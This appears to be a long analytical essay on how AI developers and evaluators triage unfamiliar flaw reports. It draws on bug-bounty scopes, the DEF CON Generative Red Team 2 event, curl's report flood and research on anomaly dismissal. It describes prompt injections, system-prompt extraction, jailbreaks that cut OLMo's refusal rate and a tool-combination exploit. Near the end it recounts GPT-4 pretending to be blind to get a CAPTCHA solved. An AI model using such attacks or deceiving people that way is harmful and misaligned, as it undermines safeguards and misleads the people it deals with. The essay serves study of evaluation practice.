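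Each of these is a sensible reason to turn away some reports, but the second carries the greatest risk of wrongly rejecting an unclassified finding. The teacher was worried that the tutor gave a hint whenever a child asked for one, which is exactly how its makers expected it to behave.

Piao and colleagues count nine companies that actively encourage reports about AI, and four of these invite reports of problems that nobody has listed yet. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tells reporters that its categories "are not exhaustive". Another 29 companies simply add AI to their existing security rules, and five of those accept only reports of well-known types of attack.

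Eight companies, including OpenAI, direct reports of AI problems outside their bounty's scope to a separate form or address, usually without a reward. This works if someone competent reads the reports, but Piao and colleagues could not see which department reads them and leave the question to future research.

Google shows how much can depend on one line of a scope. Google (2023) listed four kinds of prompt attack in its bounty rules and accepted three:

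- prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets;
- prompt injections into tools whose answers decide something that directly affects victims;
- extraction of the hidden instructions given to a model, if they contain sensitive information.

The fourth kind was using a product to generate forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session". Google sent such reports to a separate channel for content problems. Longpre and colleagues use the same example, but it may be out of date. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, and two of its staff admitted that, before then, the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

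Press accounts of the new rules differ on whether prompt injections are covered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, while TechRadar includes prompt injections among the vulnerabilities covered. Perhaps Google now rewards reports of the damage an injection does rather than reports of the injection itself.

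The phrase "in your own session" makes sense for security, where the attacker and the victim are normally different people. Someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting him is not the victim of an attack. But in the cases of emotional reliance that OpenAI was slow to test for, the users themselves were at risk, and everything happened in their own sessions. A reviewer who applied Google's rule correctly would send every such report to the content channel, where its handling would depend on whether the staff saw more in it than one bad answer.

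### A flaw outside the threat model

A *threat model* is a team's account of which attacks it plans to defend against and which it leaves to others. In February 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's assistant use other software on a person's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports both companies' positions.

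LayerX said an outsider could run code on the user's machine without the user clicking anything, and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. According to the article, the flaw affects 50 extensions and might affect more than 10,000 active users. Anthropic declined to act because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It said the extensions are tools for a user's own computer, and that users choose to install them and decide what they may do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has let the tools run without asking first. Roy Paz of LayerX answered that assistants are useful only if people give them deep access, and that AI companies then disown the consequences. He wants an explicit division of responsibility for security.

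Anthropic and LayerX mostly agree on what the software does but disagree about who should prevent the harm, which further testing would not settle. Anthropic has a point, since any program can do damage if its owner gives it full control of a computer. But LayerX complained about how the assistant combines tools, passing material from a low-risk one to a high-risk one. A user who sensibly approved each tool may never have considered the combination. If the threat model covers only individual permissions, it will exclude flaws in how tools are combined, however severe the result.

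LayerX, which sells security products, assigned the severity score itself. Still, the case shows why "out of scope" is a weak reason to stop thinking about a report. The label means that this team will not fix the problem, but someone else may still need to.

### Significance at Generative Red Team 2

Generative Red Team 2 took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and replies. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, its partner in safety work, formed a "vendor panel" that acted as the company. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

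The panel's basic rule was simple. If a report gave the institute reason to change the *model card*, the public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, the reporter earned a bounty. Under AI Village's *Rubric* (AI Village is the volunteer group that hosted the event), judges graded each report on three questions:

- **Significance:** does the report show a violation of the model card? The grades were low, concern and violation.
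- **Consistency:** does a published evaluation already cover this behaviour? The grades were consistent, inconsistent and unknown.
- **Evidence:** is the argument good? The grades were adequate and sound, mixed, and inadequate or unsound.

The organisers told participants to aim for "violation", "unknown" and "adequate". "Unknown" meant that the behaviour was well outside what the published evaluations had tested, so the rubric favoured findings that an ordinary scope check would tend to exclude. Participants who wanted to overturn an existing test result faced a higher standard of proof. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* went further and suggested looking for groups that no benchmark covered, such as the Māori, or for something entirely new.

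The significance grade, by contrast, makes unfamiliar reports harder to accept, because it is hard to violate a card that does not mention the subject. The panel reduced this problem by asking, in its standard feedback, for either a claim in the card that the evidence contradicted or evidence that the card lacked something it should contain. A reviewer who assumed that the card was complete could not accept reports of omissions.

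Outside the event, reviewers usually judge significance by severity, using scales based on known harms. Asana, which makes work-management software, excludes AI bugs with "no measurable security impact", according to Piao and colleagues. That rule is fair for a security team, but an unclassified finding often has no measurable impact of any kind because nobody has built a way to measure it. A reviewer can easily mistake this for a lack of impact.

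The panel could not examine 200 reports in depth, a task McGregor and colleagues compare to 200 small peer reviews. It reviewed them in stages, and a report received the labor-intensive checks only after passing the easier ones. The panel returned most reports to their authors at the first stage, often with a form reply, because it thought the flaws were insignificant.

The most common reason for rejection was that the report gave a proof of concept for a known failure mode without showing a systematic flaw. Because those reports covered familiar problems, we can learn less from their rejection about how the panel would have treated unfamiliar ones. Most participants were there to break through safeguards, and most of their reports were about doing so.

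### One example or a systematic flaw

A *systematic flaw* is a failure shown to recur across a defined class of inputs, not just on one prompt. In ordinary software, one example may be enough to show a flaw, because a security check that can be bypassed once is broken. A language model's answers vary, and developers expect some of them to be bad, so one bad answer may not be enough.

If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, as its card claims, a tester who tries 100 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If all 495 participants had tried 100 prompts each, such a model would have produced about 495 failures while performing exactly as documented. A single bad answer therefore gives the developer almost no new information. But if seven out of 20 varied prompts on one subject fail, the 99% figure is almost certainly wrong for that subject, provided the tester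 did not pick the 20 after seeing the results. The event's software guarded against such selection by logging every prompt and reply.

McGregor and colleagues illustrate the difference with a participant they call the security engineer, who first submitted a series of single jailbreaks and was frustrated when they were refused. He is almost certainly Dustin Farley, whose public diary gives the same total winnings to the dollar. Farley writes in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he arrived not knowing what a model card was. The judges replied to an early report that he was "on to something" and asked him to quote the claim he was disputing and compare the card's failure rate with the one he observed.

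Other participants had the same trouble, and the organisers changed the rules after the first day. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that a report showing the need for a change to the card would now earn $500, ten times the earlier sum. A new lower tier paid $50 for a single prompt that produced a violation. The judges reviewed every report again and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because people could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, the organisers then removed them from the lower tier, so a jailbreak could only earn the $500 bounty.

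This annoyed Farley, the security engineer, again, but it also led him to work until three in the morning, running 20 different prompts 25 times each. When the judges asked for more data, he added prompts that worked, some that worked better and some that did not work at all. The result went into the model card. When a user altered the text of a harmful request in a particular way, OLMo's refusal rate fell from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%, so roughly three times as many harmful requests got through. Farley won a second $500 bounty for a weakness in one category of requests, and $2,350 in total.

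McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies build their process around systematic flaws but keep some limited way of recognising single examples. Under the final rules, a single example of something other than a jailbreak still qualified for $50, so the panel asked for more evidence about the familiar problem than about unfamiliar ones. McGregor and colleagues do not stress this merit, but it seems sensible because the first example of a new failure may be the only lead anyone has, whereas the hundredth jailbreak adds little.

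Findings that are rare or depend on a user's history are harder to reproduce. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like another person's medical data during ordinary use. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed further reports, one of which reviewers marked as a duplicate. OpenAI later reopened the case, after a wider internal review had confirmed an underlying fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The company fixed the fault, and Uzonyi received the top priority rating and $2,000.

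This is the reporter's own account, and it overstates the evidence in places. He writes that the data belonged to another user, but the same document records that OpenAI did not confirm this. His point about triage holds whether or not the data was another user's. An invented medical record and a leaked one can look identical to the person who receives them, and repeating the prompt cannot show which it is, so someone inside the company has to check its records. The first reviewer could reasonably ask for more information, but Uzonyi could not supply evidence from those records.

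### Comparing the finding with the documentation

Another participant at the event, whom McGregor and colleagues call the policy researcher, read the model card instead of attacking the filter. The card claimed that OLMo supported all the common uses of a language model, and the researcher noticed that these could include legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to say that the model was not for legal advice. According to Farley, the researcher's report won the prize for the best single submission.

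| | Security engineer | Policy researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the model card | The system refuses harmful requests at a stated rate | The model supports all common uses |
| What the report showed | Refusals drop sharply for a defined class of prompts | One common use is unsafe |
| Main difficulty | Collecting enough data | Noticing what the card implied |
| Change to the card | A lower refusal rate for that class | An explicit warning against legal advice |

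The policy researcher's report is the better example of an unclassified finding, since nobody had to defeat a safeguard to produce the problem. It also succeeded partly by luck. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants did not receive. If the panel had compared the report with all the institute's documentation, it could have closed the case because the use was already forbidden, and people who read only the model card would still have thought that legal advice was fine.

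McGregor and colleagues say the new warning substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed invented case law in court. That seems optimistic, because the model itself did not change, and lawyers who do not check citations may not read the model card that contains the warning.

The comparison depends on the developer having said what the system is for. The event defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", wording that comes from Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a 2024 proposal for handling such reports. Most model cards give test scores but state no intended use. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) argue in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that, under this definition, nothing a model does can be a flaw if its card states no intent. The user had a purpose in mind, but the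 developer never agreed to it, so there is "nothing to report against". The organisers wrote intended uses into OLMo's card for this reason.

If the tutoring company promises only "correct and patient explanations" in its documentation, a reviewer can reasonably close the teacher's report, because it doesn't contradict that promise. The same report describes a flaw if the company promises that pupils will learn to solve problems by themselves. This definition gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises less is harder to fault. Longpre and colleagues avoid part of the problem by also counting breaches of an *implicit* policy, though the reporter and the company may then disagree about what was implied.

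A developer can state its intent in two ways. *Denylisting* means allowing every use except those it has found to be unsafe, as the panel did with legal advice. *Allowlisting* means naming the permitted uses and forbidding all others. McGregor and colleagues observe that current practice is closer to denylisting, as developers advertise general-purpose models and disclaim particular uses once they go wrong. Safety engineers in other fields work more like allowlisters, building evidence that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The organisers think a mixture is probably best, and suggest that a company with nobody able to judge reports about a use, such as medicine, should consider forbidding that use.

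Each kind of list has a drawback for unclassified findings. Under a denylist, reviewers can accept a report about a surprising use, but somebody usually has to run into the danger first. Under an allowlist, people know in advance what the developer has checked, but reviewers can dismiss a report about any other use by saying that the person should not have been using the product that way. Children who confide in a maths tutor will do so whether or not the company lists that use, and McGregor and colleagues concede that allowlisting does not prevent misuse.

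Reviewers can also compare a finding with the wrong document. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This setup made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see it. The published scores for each component could have been accurate while the combination did worse, so a reviewer who checked only those scores might have dismissed a correct report.

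### Decision and appeal

After these checks, a team can fix the problem, change the documentation, pass the report to someone else or reject it. Some of the event's decisions required judgement. Whether a reply was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the country, since an image of a religious figure may be a crime in one place and welcome in another. The panel had legal experts to consult. It also acknowledges that it could probably assess every report partly because the participants were mostly hackers and sent in similar ones. A company with millions of ordinary users would receive reports that nobody on its triage team was qualified to assess, and reviewers who did not understand a report would be tempted to call it insignificant.

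Participants could appeal the vendor panel's decisions to the event's organisers. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions and helped them repair weak reports. People could also walk up to the judges' table and argue. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without this contact, which is expensive and hard to reproduce online.

Companies promise reporters less. Of the policies Piao and colleagues examined, 65% of those mentioning AI gave a time frame for a response, compared with 31% of the others. A reporter whose report is rejected and who has no appeal body can send it again or go public. Uzonyi sent his again, and it worked. LayerX went public and got a fuller explanation from Anthropic, but no promise of a fix.

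## Why evaluators dismiss what their categories do not cover

The reviewer who closed Uzonyi's first report had a defensible reason, as did most others who turned reports away. But these reasons could still be wrong, and people may settle on them because of how they think or where they work. Psychologists, philosophers and sociologists have offered several explanations for this, drawn from studying science students, mathematicians, a woman with no word for harassment, medical record-keeping and rocket engineers. None of them studied AI evaluators, so any prediction about an evaluation team is an inference unless interviews with people in similar jobs support it.

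### Responses to an anomaly

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) asked why science students keep mistaken beliefs after seeing evidence against them. They gathered examples from classrooms, experiments and the history of science, and sorted people's responses into seven types. People accept the data and give up a central part of their theory in only one of the seven.

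A team's evaluation framework works somewhat like a theory. The tutoring company's theory is roughly that the tutor is safe if its replies are safe. When the teacher reports that her pupils have stopped trying, a reviewer could respond in any of the seven ways.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? | What the reviewer tells the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | Nothing |
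| Rejecting | No | No | "You didn't measure how hard they tried before, so you can't know" |
| Excluding | Yes, or takes no view | No | "This is about teaching, not safety" |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | No | "Our tests will probably explain this one day. We'll look again next year" |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | No | "They ask sooner because they trust the tutor, which is good" |
| Making a peripheral change | Yes | Partly | "We'll warn schools that it doesn't suit pupils who give up easily" |
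| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | "Good replies don't guarantee a good tutor. We need to test what pupils can do alone" |

Five years later, Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported it, but the two psychologists added an eighth response, in which people say they are unsure whether the data are valid. A reviewer who tells the teacher "you may be right, but we can't tell" has neither accepted nor rejected her report.

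In one experiment covered in the 1993 report, undergraduates read about the theory that a meteor killed the dinosaurs. Those who had read many pieces of supporting evidence were less likely to abandon the theory when they saw contradictory data than those who had read only one. Personal stakes also make people more resistant. In a study that Chinn and Brewer cite, heavy caffeine consumers found more fault with research linking caffeine to disease than light consumers did. A team that has spent months building four tests, and has just passed them, has both supporting evidence and a personal stake as reasons to resist contradictory data.

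In another experiment they describe, the psychologist Michael Gorman told people who were trying to discover a rule that there was a 20% chance that evidence against their hypothesis was an error. They often rejected the contradictory evidence, apparently assuming it was one of the errors. AI evaluators are in a similar position. They know that models vary and graders make mistakes, so they can always dismiss contradictory evidence for the same reason.

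Expertise may not keep evaluators from dismissing such evidence. In a 1979 study of opinions on capital punishment, people became less sure of their view after reading research that contradicted it. They then read a critique of the research methods and became more convinced of their view than they were at the start. Chinn and Brewer infer that people who knew enough to think of such criticisms themselves would have rejected the research immediately. An experienced evaluator could list ten flaws in the teacher's observations, some of them real, where a parent might think of none.

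People change their minds more readily when the evidence is unambiguous and someone offers another explanation. In one rule-discovery experiment, 91% of participants who found clear evidence against their hypothesis switched to a correct or partly correct one, while most of those with ambiguous evidence did not. The teacher would therefore do better to suggest a mechanism, such as pupils having learned that asking for a hint takes less effort than attempting the problem.

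Much of this evidence concerns individual students, whereas an evaluation team has colleagues, procedures and deadlines. The students were also often defending beliefs that their teachers knew to be false, but a reviewer has no known answers to check against. Protecting a theory is sometimes right. If the Earth moves around the sun, the stars should appear to shift over six months, but early astronomers saw no shift. Copernicus kept his theory and supposed that the stars were extremely far away, which sounded like an excuse but was correct. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimates that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time.

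Not all scientists resist surprising results. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe the historical evidence as mixed, since some famous scientists deliberately pursued them. A team can use the taxonomy to recognise what it did with a report, but not to judge whether that was a mistake.

### Defining the problem away

The reviewer who answers "this is about teaching, not safety" relies on a definition. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, shows how far a clever person can take this. He imagines a classroom arguing about polyhedra, roughly solids with flat faces. For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Other familiar solids also give 2, and the teacher offers a proof that all polyhedra do. The teacher first imagines the solid as a hollow rubber skin, then cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat.

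A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this is a "monster" and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and Alpha has produced two. Alpha joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface and gives 3. Delta answers that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. When Alpha produces a picture frame, which obeys that rule and gives 0, Delta adds another requirement. At one point Alpha asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds.

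The teacher calls Delta's method *monster-barring* and rejects it as ad hoc, since Delta changes the definition each time he meets a case he wants to keep out. A better method is to find the step in the proof that fails. The hollow cube won't stretch flat after someone removes a face, so the class can restrict the formula to solids that do. Lakatos calls this *lemma-incorporation*, a lemma being an intermediate step in a proof. The formula then covers fewer solids, but the class learns something about why it works.

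*Exception-barring* lies between these. People admit the counterexample but exclude that type of case from the claim. The judges at Generative Red Team 2 did something similar when they changed OLMo's model card to say that the model was not for legal advice. The change made the card more accurate but did not explain why the advice was bad or which other uses might fail in the same way.

Lakatos's account suggests that a team under pressure will narrow its definitions. The tutoring company might say that by "harm" it has always meant harmful content. It could even define harm as whatever its four tests detect, and then no teacher could ever report a new kind of harm. To use a teacher's report as Lakatos recommends, the company would look for the faulty step in its own reasoning. It had assumed that if each reply helps a stuck child, the tutor helps the child. It would now claim only that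 single replies are good, acknowledge that nobody has measured their effect over a school term, and test that next.

Whether an appeal to scope is monster-barring depends on whether the team had drawn the boundary before the report came in. Google had already published its rule about content produced "in your own session", so a reviewer who used it to exclude a later report was applying an existing boundary, even if that boundary was badly placed. Anthropic's reply to LayerX is harder to judge without knowing whether Anthropic's threat model already excluded attacks that combine tools. Nobody seems to have counted how often evaluation teams redraw a boundary after seeing a report.

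The comparison with mathematics also has limits. Euler's formula was supposed to hold for every polyhedron, so one exception refuted it, whereas one bad reply rarely refutes a model card. A systematic flaw is the equivalent of Alpha's counterexample, the hollow cube. Redefinition can be useful, too. Lakatos notes that Delta's definition of a polyhedron as a surface suits topologists, who study surfaces for their own sake. An evaluation team may likewise be right to separate teaching quality from safety, as long as someone then takes responsibility for teaching quality.

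### Missing concepts and unheard ones

Unlike Lakatos's pupils, who argue over the meaning of a word they all know, the people the philosopher Miranda Fricker considers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) have no word for what has happened to them. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a senior academic had repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only cite "personal reasons" for leaving, and her claim failed. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

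Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice* (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation). A gap in society's shared concepts keeps someone from understanding or explaining an important experience, and the gap exists because people like her had little say in forming those concepts. Someone with a disease that no doctor has yet identified may be just as unable to explain it, but Fricker counts that as bad luck because the gap has a different cause.

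On this account, a team will tend to find reports vague when they come from people who did not help write its taxonomy. It may close them without feeling that it has dismissed anything, as the official who handled Wood's claim may have done. Some evidence suggests that evaluators have little contact with users. Ren and colleagues interviewed red-teamers in China and found that few drew on research about users. One said his company recruited "high-quality users" for its tests, but it wanted them as attackers. Asked whom red-teaming was meant to protect, interviewees variously named people who believe things easily, teenagers, and "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. The interviews show that many testers had to imagine the people they were protecting, but not that any user lacked the words for a harm.

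In separate articles in 2012, the philosophers Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson questioned whether the words are usually missing. They argued that marginalised groups often have good concepts for their experiences, but that more powerful people decline to learn or use them. The teacher might say that the tutor never removes its *scaffolding*, a common term in education for support that a teacher gives a learner and gradually withdraws. A reviewer who doesn't know the concept may read her message as an odd complaint about a helpful product.

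Allan Brooks's messages to OpenAI fit this version better than Fricker's original one, since he described the harm in detail but got advice about personalisation settings. They fit only loosely, because nothing suggests that staff misunderstood him because he belonged to a marginalised group. People can also go unheard for more ordinary reasons, such as a support team working from a script.

A sceptic could object that we don't need to talk about concepts here, because the team may understand the teacher well and just have too little evidence. She is one person describing a few classes, with no comparison group. Similarly, OpenAI had a name for emotional reliance in August 2024 but lacked proof that it had harmed anyone.

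The usual response is that concepts influence which evidence people collect. The tutoring company counts harmful replies because it thinks of harm as something in a reply. Nobody there will count the problems that pupils attempt alone until someone thinks the number matters, so the company could wait years for evidence it has no way to collect.

This reply is sound, but sometimes evaluators have the concept and lack only evidence. In OpenAI's case the objection seems largely right, because once the company had named the problem, it knew roughly what to study and began within months. Asking the reviewer what would change her mind is a simple way to tell which is missing. If she answers "fewer unaided attempts than in similar classes without the tutor", she has the concept and needs data. If she can't think of anything, more letters from teachers probably won't help, because she lacks the concept.

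### Filed under "other", or accepted by degrees

*Sorting Things Out* (Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, 1999) examines classification systems such as the International Classification of Diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Any list that people use in practice needs a *residual category*, such as "other", "not elsewhere classified" or "personal reasons", because nobody can foresee every case. The cases in it may have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else, and people who see only the totals cannot tell them apart.

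Suppose the tutoring company receives 400 reports a year and files 60 of them under "other". On a monthly chart, "other" is a short bar of about five reports. Complaints about passive pupils could go from none of those five to all of them without changing the bar's height. If a different reviewer closes each one, nobody will know that the company has received the same complaint many times.

This follows from how such charts work, but direct evidence from AI teams is missing. A residual category also has the advantage of keeping cases that fit nowhere else together, so someone who reads them all may notice a pattern. A form without an "other" box leads people to choose a wrong heading, which may be worse, since nobody would look for signs of delusion among questions about personalisation settings.

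In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people became used to a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. When later flights came back with more damage, they accepted a wider range of it. In January 1986 the seals failed on Challenger, and all seven people aboard died. Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She found that the people involved had largely followed their organisation's rules, so it can happen without anyone being reckless.

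Safe returns were weaker evidence that the space shuttle was safe than they must have seemed. The Challenger disaster happened on the programme's 25th flight. Even if every flight had carried a 3% chance of disaster, the programme would have had a 48% chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.97²⁴).

If AI teams behave in the same way, a strange result that alarms them before one release will seem like a known quirk by the third release. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 Instant despite its worse scores on emotional reliance may be an example, though one release isn't enough to show that OpenAI's standards drifted. OpenAI also published those scores and later made the tests harder.

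*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, cites Vaughan's book among work on how routine practices contribute to accidents. Drawing on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, it argues that red-teamers should examine the organisation that builds a model as well as the model's replies. This recommendation does not establish that AI teams normalise failures. Vaughan's case also has a selection problem, because she studied a decision that ended in disaster, and historians rarely study organisations that get used to a harmless anomaly.

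### When people agree and nothing changes

Interviews in technology companies suggest that a report can fail even when everyone likes it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at such companies. They generally found product teams "agreeable" and willing to help, but their recommendations often led to no change. Judging by their job descriptions, few of them were red-teamers, so extending the findings to evaluators is again an inference. It seems a fairly safe one, since both groups bring unwelcome news to people who are trying to ship a product. More than 150 people were invited, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may be unusual.

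One obstacle is that decision-makers trust numbers over judgement. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that cold weather would make the seals less reliable, but they could not supply the figures that managers wanted. In a milder case in April 2025, OpenAI gave good A/B results more weight than its testers' unease about GPT-4o. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to use evidence of real-world harm to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. He saw no such evidence while he was there, and doubted that anyone could predict the future so precisely.

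Companies do not always apply this standard to both sides. Some product teams assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but an employee who often heard this worry said he did not see it happen in practice. An unclassified finding is especially vulnerable to a one-sided demand for numbers, because the product's benefits already have a metric and the new harm does not. Still, if a team gave up on numbers, its decisions would depend on which member was most persuasive.

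A second obstacle is that no one is responsible for fixing the problem. *Minimum Viable Ethics*, another interview study, found that AI ethics staff have far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them.

Several participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) seemed content with this and saw their role as providing information, not making decisions. This works only if someone else makes the decisions. Ali and colleagues interviewed staff who had met product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even when only the product team understood the model.

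Frequent reorganisations made this worse. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. Unclear ownership is probably a bigger problem for unclassified findings than for most others, since a report's category usually determines who receives it.

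Launch dates add to the pressure. Employees told Ali and colleagues that product teams rarely opposed their suggestions outright but said there was no time before the launch. One former engineer said that no vice-president would defend a team that got in the way of somebody's product. People who raised concerns early in a product's design had better experiences, because their suggestions could still shape it. A team that starts red-teaming just before release may already know how to fix a familiar failure, but it has no time to write the definition, test and threshold that a new category needs.

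Managers may also see a finding as something other than a warning. An outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that his team had generated false news of a weather disaster and made it entertaining. His managers first thought it might work as social media promotion for the product. Later in the same project, they angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks.

Finally, reviewers who share a background may overlook the same things. Only two of the 17 people in the Chinese study were women, and the average age was 26. One of the women said a session on detecting pornography felt uncomfortable when a man presented the material and much more normal when a woman did. The make-up of a team can affect how freely people discuss a finding, though her remark does not show that it affects which findings they accept.

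In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, subject experts, academics and company staff gave priority to different risks. Their backgrounds may partly explain this, but the teams also differed in how much time and access they had, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of background. Using language models as red-teamers did not remove the gaps in coverage, because developers often trained the offensiveness detector on existing collections of dialogue, which cover only certain kinds of offence.

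Hiring different people helps only if they can speak up safely. Employees told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more caution was risky, and that co-workers from marginalised groups often cared most about the work and felt the pressure most. One man left his company partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. The tutoring company could hire a former teacher who would recognise the passivity problem at once, but she might keep quiet if her promotion depended on launching on time.

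## How much evidence an unfamiliar report should need

Evaluators who dismiss a strange report because a launch is near may still be right that the report is mistaken. Most strange reports could be, and a team that investigated every one thoroughly would have no time for its ordinary tests. The team has to decide how much evidence a report needs before investigating it further.

### What a flood of reports costs

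Nobody seems to have published the share of unclassified findings that turn out to be real, but software security offers some figures for comparison. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he writes that seven experienced maintainers were receiving three or four security reports a week. Each report took them between a few hours and several days to assess, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

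curl had paid for valid reports since 2019. The Czech technology site Root.cz, in Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, says that the programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. The share of reports that curl confirmed was above 15% until about 2024 but fell below 5% in 2025, when roughly a fifth of all reports were obviously faulty AI output. Such reports looked professional, with function names and line numbers, but the functions sometimes didn't exist. Another project, urllib3, received a report about its support for an obsolete protocol that it explicitly forbids.

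Stenberg tried several filters, according to LWN, a Linux and free software news site. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, some identified ordinary bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. curl ended the bounty that month to remove the incentive for poor reports.

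Ignoring everything written by AI would have been a serious mistake within months, though the maintainers might reasonably have decided to do it. By April the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%, and about 30% of reports described ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that bogus reports were "practically gone", although every one of the hundreds of reports that curl had recently received involved AI to some extent.

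Better vulnerability reports made more work for curl because they arrived about once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025, and took longer to assess, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The project stopped handling vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers who pay for support, according to OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*.

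In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg considers the reports good but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The count was also low because curl's overloaded team had openly narrowed its definition of a vulnerability and begun to treat far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

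The curl reports are easier to judge than most unclassified findings because they claim a familiar kind of flaw, which a short program can often demonstrate. The teacher who thinks her pupils have become passive has no comparable way to demonstrate it. We can infer from curl that checking reports takes up scarce experts' time and that the share of sound reports can triple in a few months, but not how many reports like hers are right.

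### What a vivid transcript can prove

A report can also be accurate about what a model wrote but wrong about what it means. The fullest argument for caution concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

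A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and that Nim might just be signing until he got a treat.

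Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research: it relies on anecdotes, it often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, its theory is unclear, and its authors exaggerate their findings. Their best-known example comes from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, which says that the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

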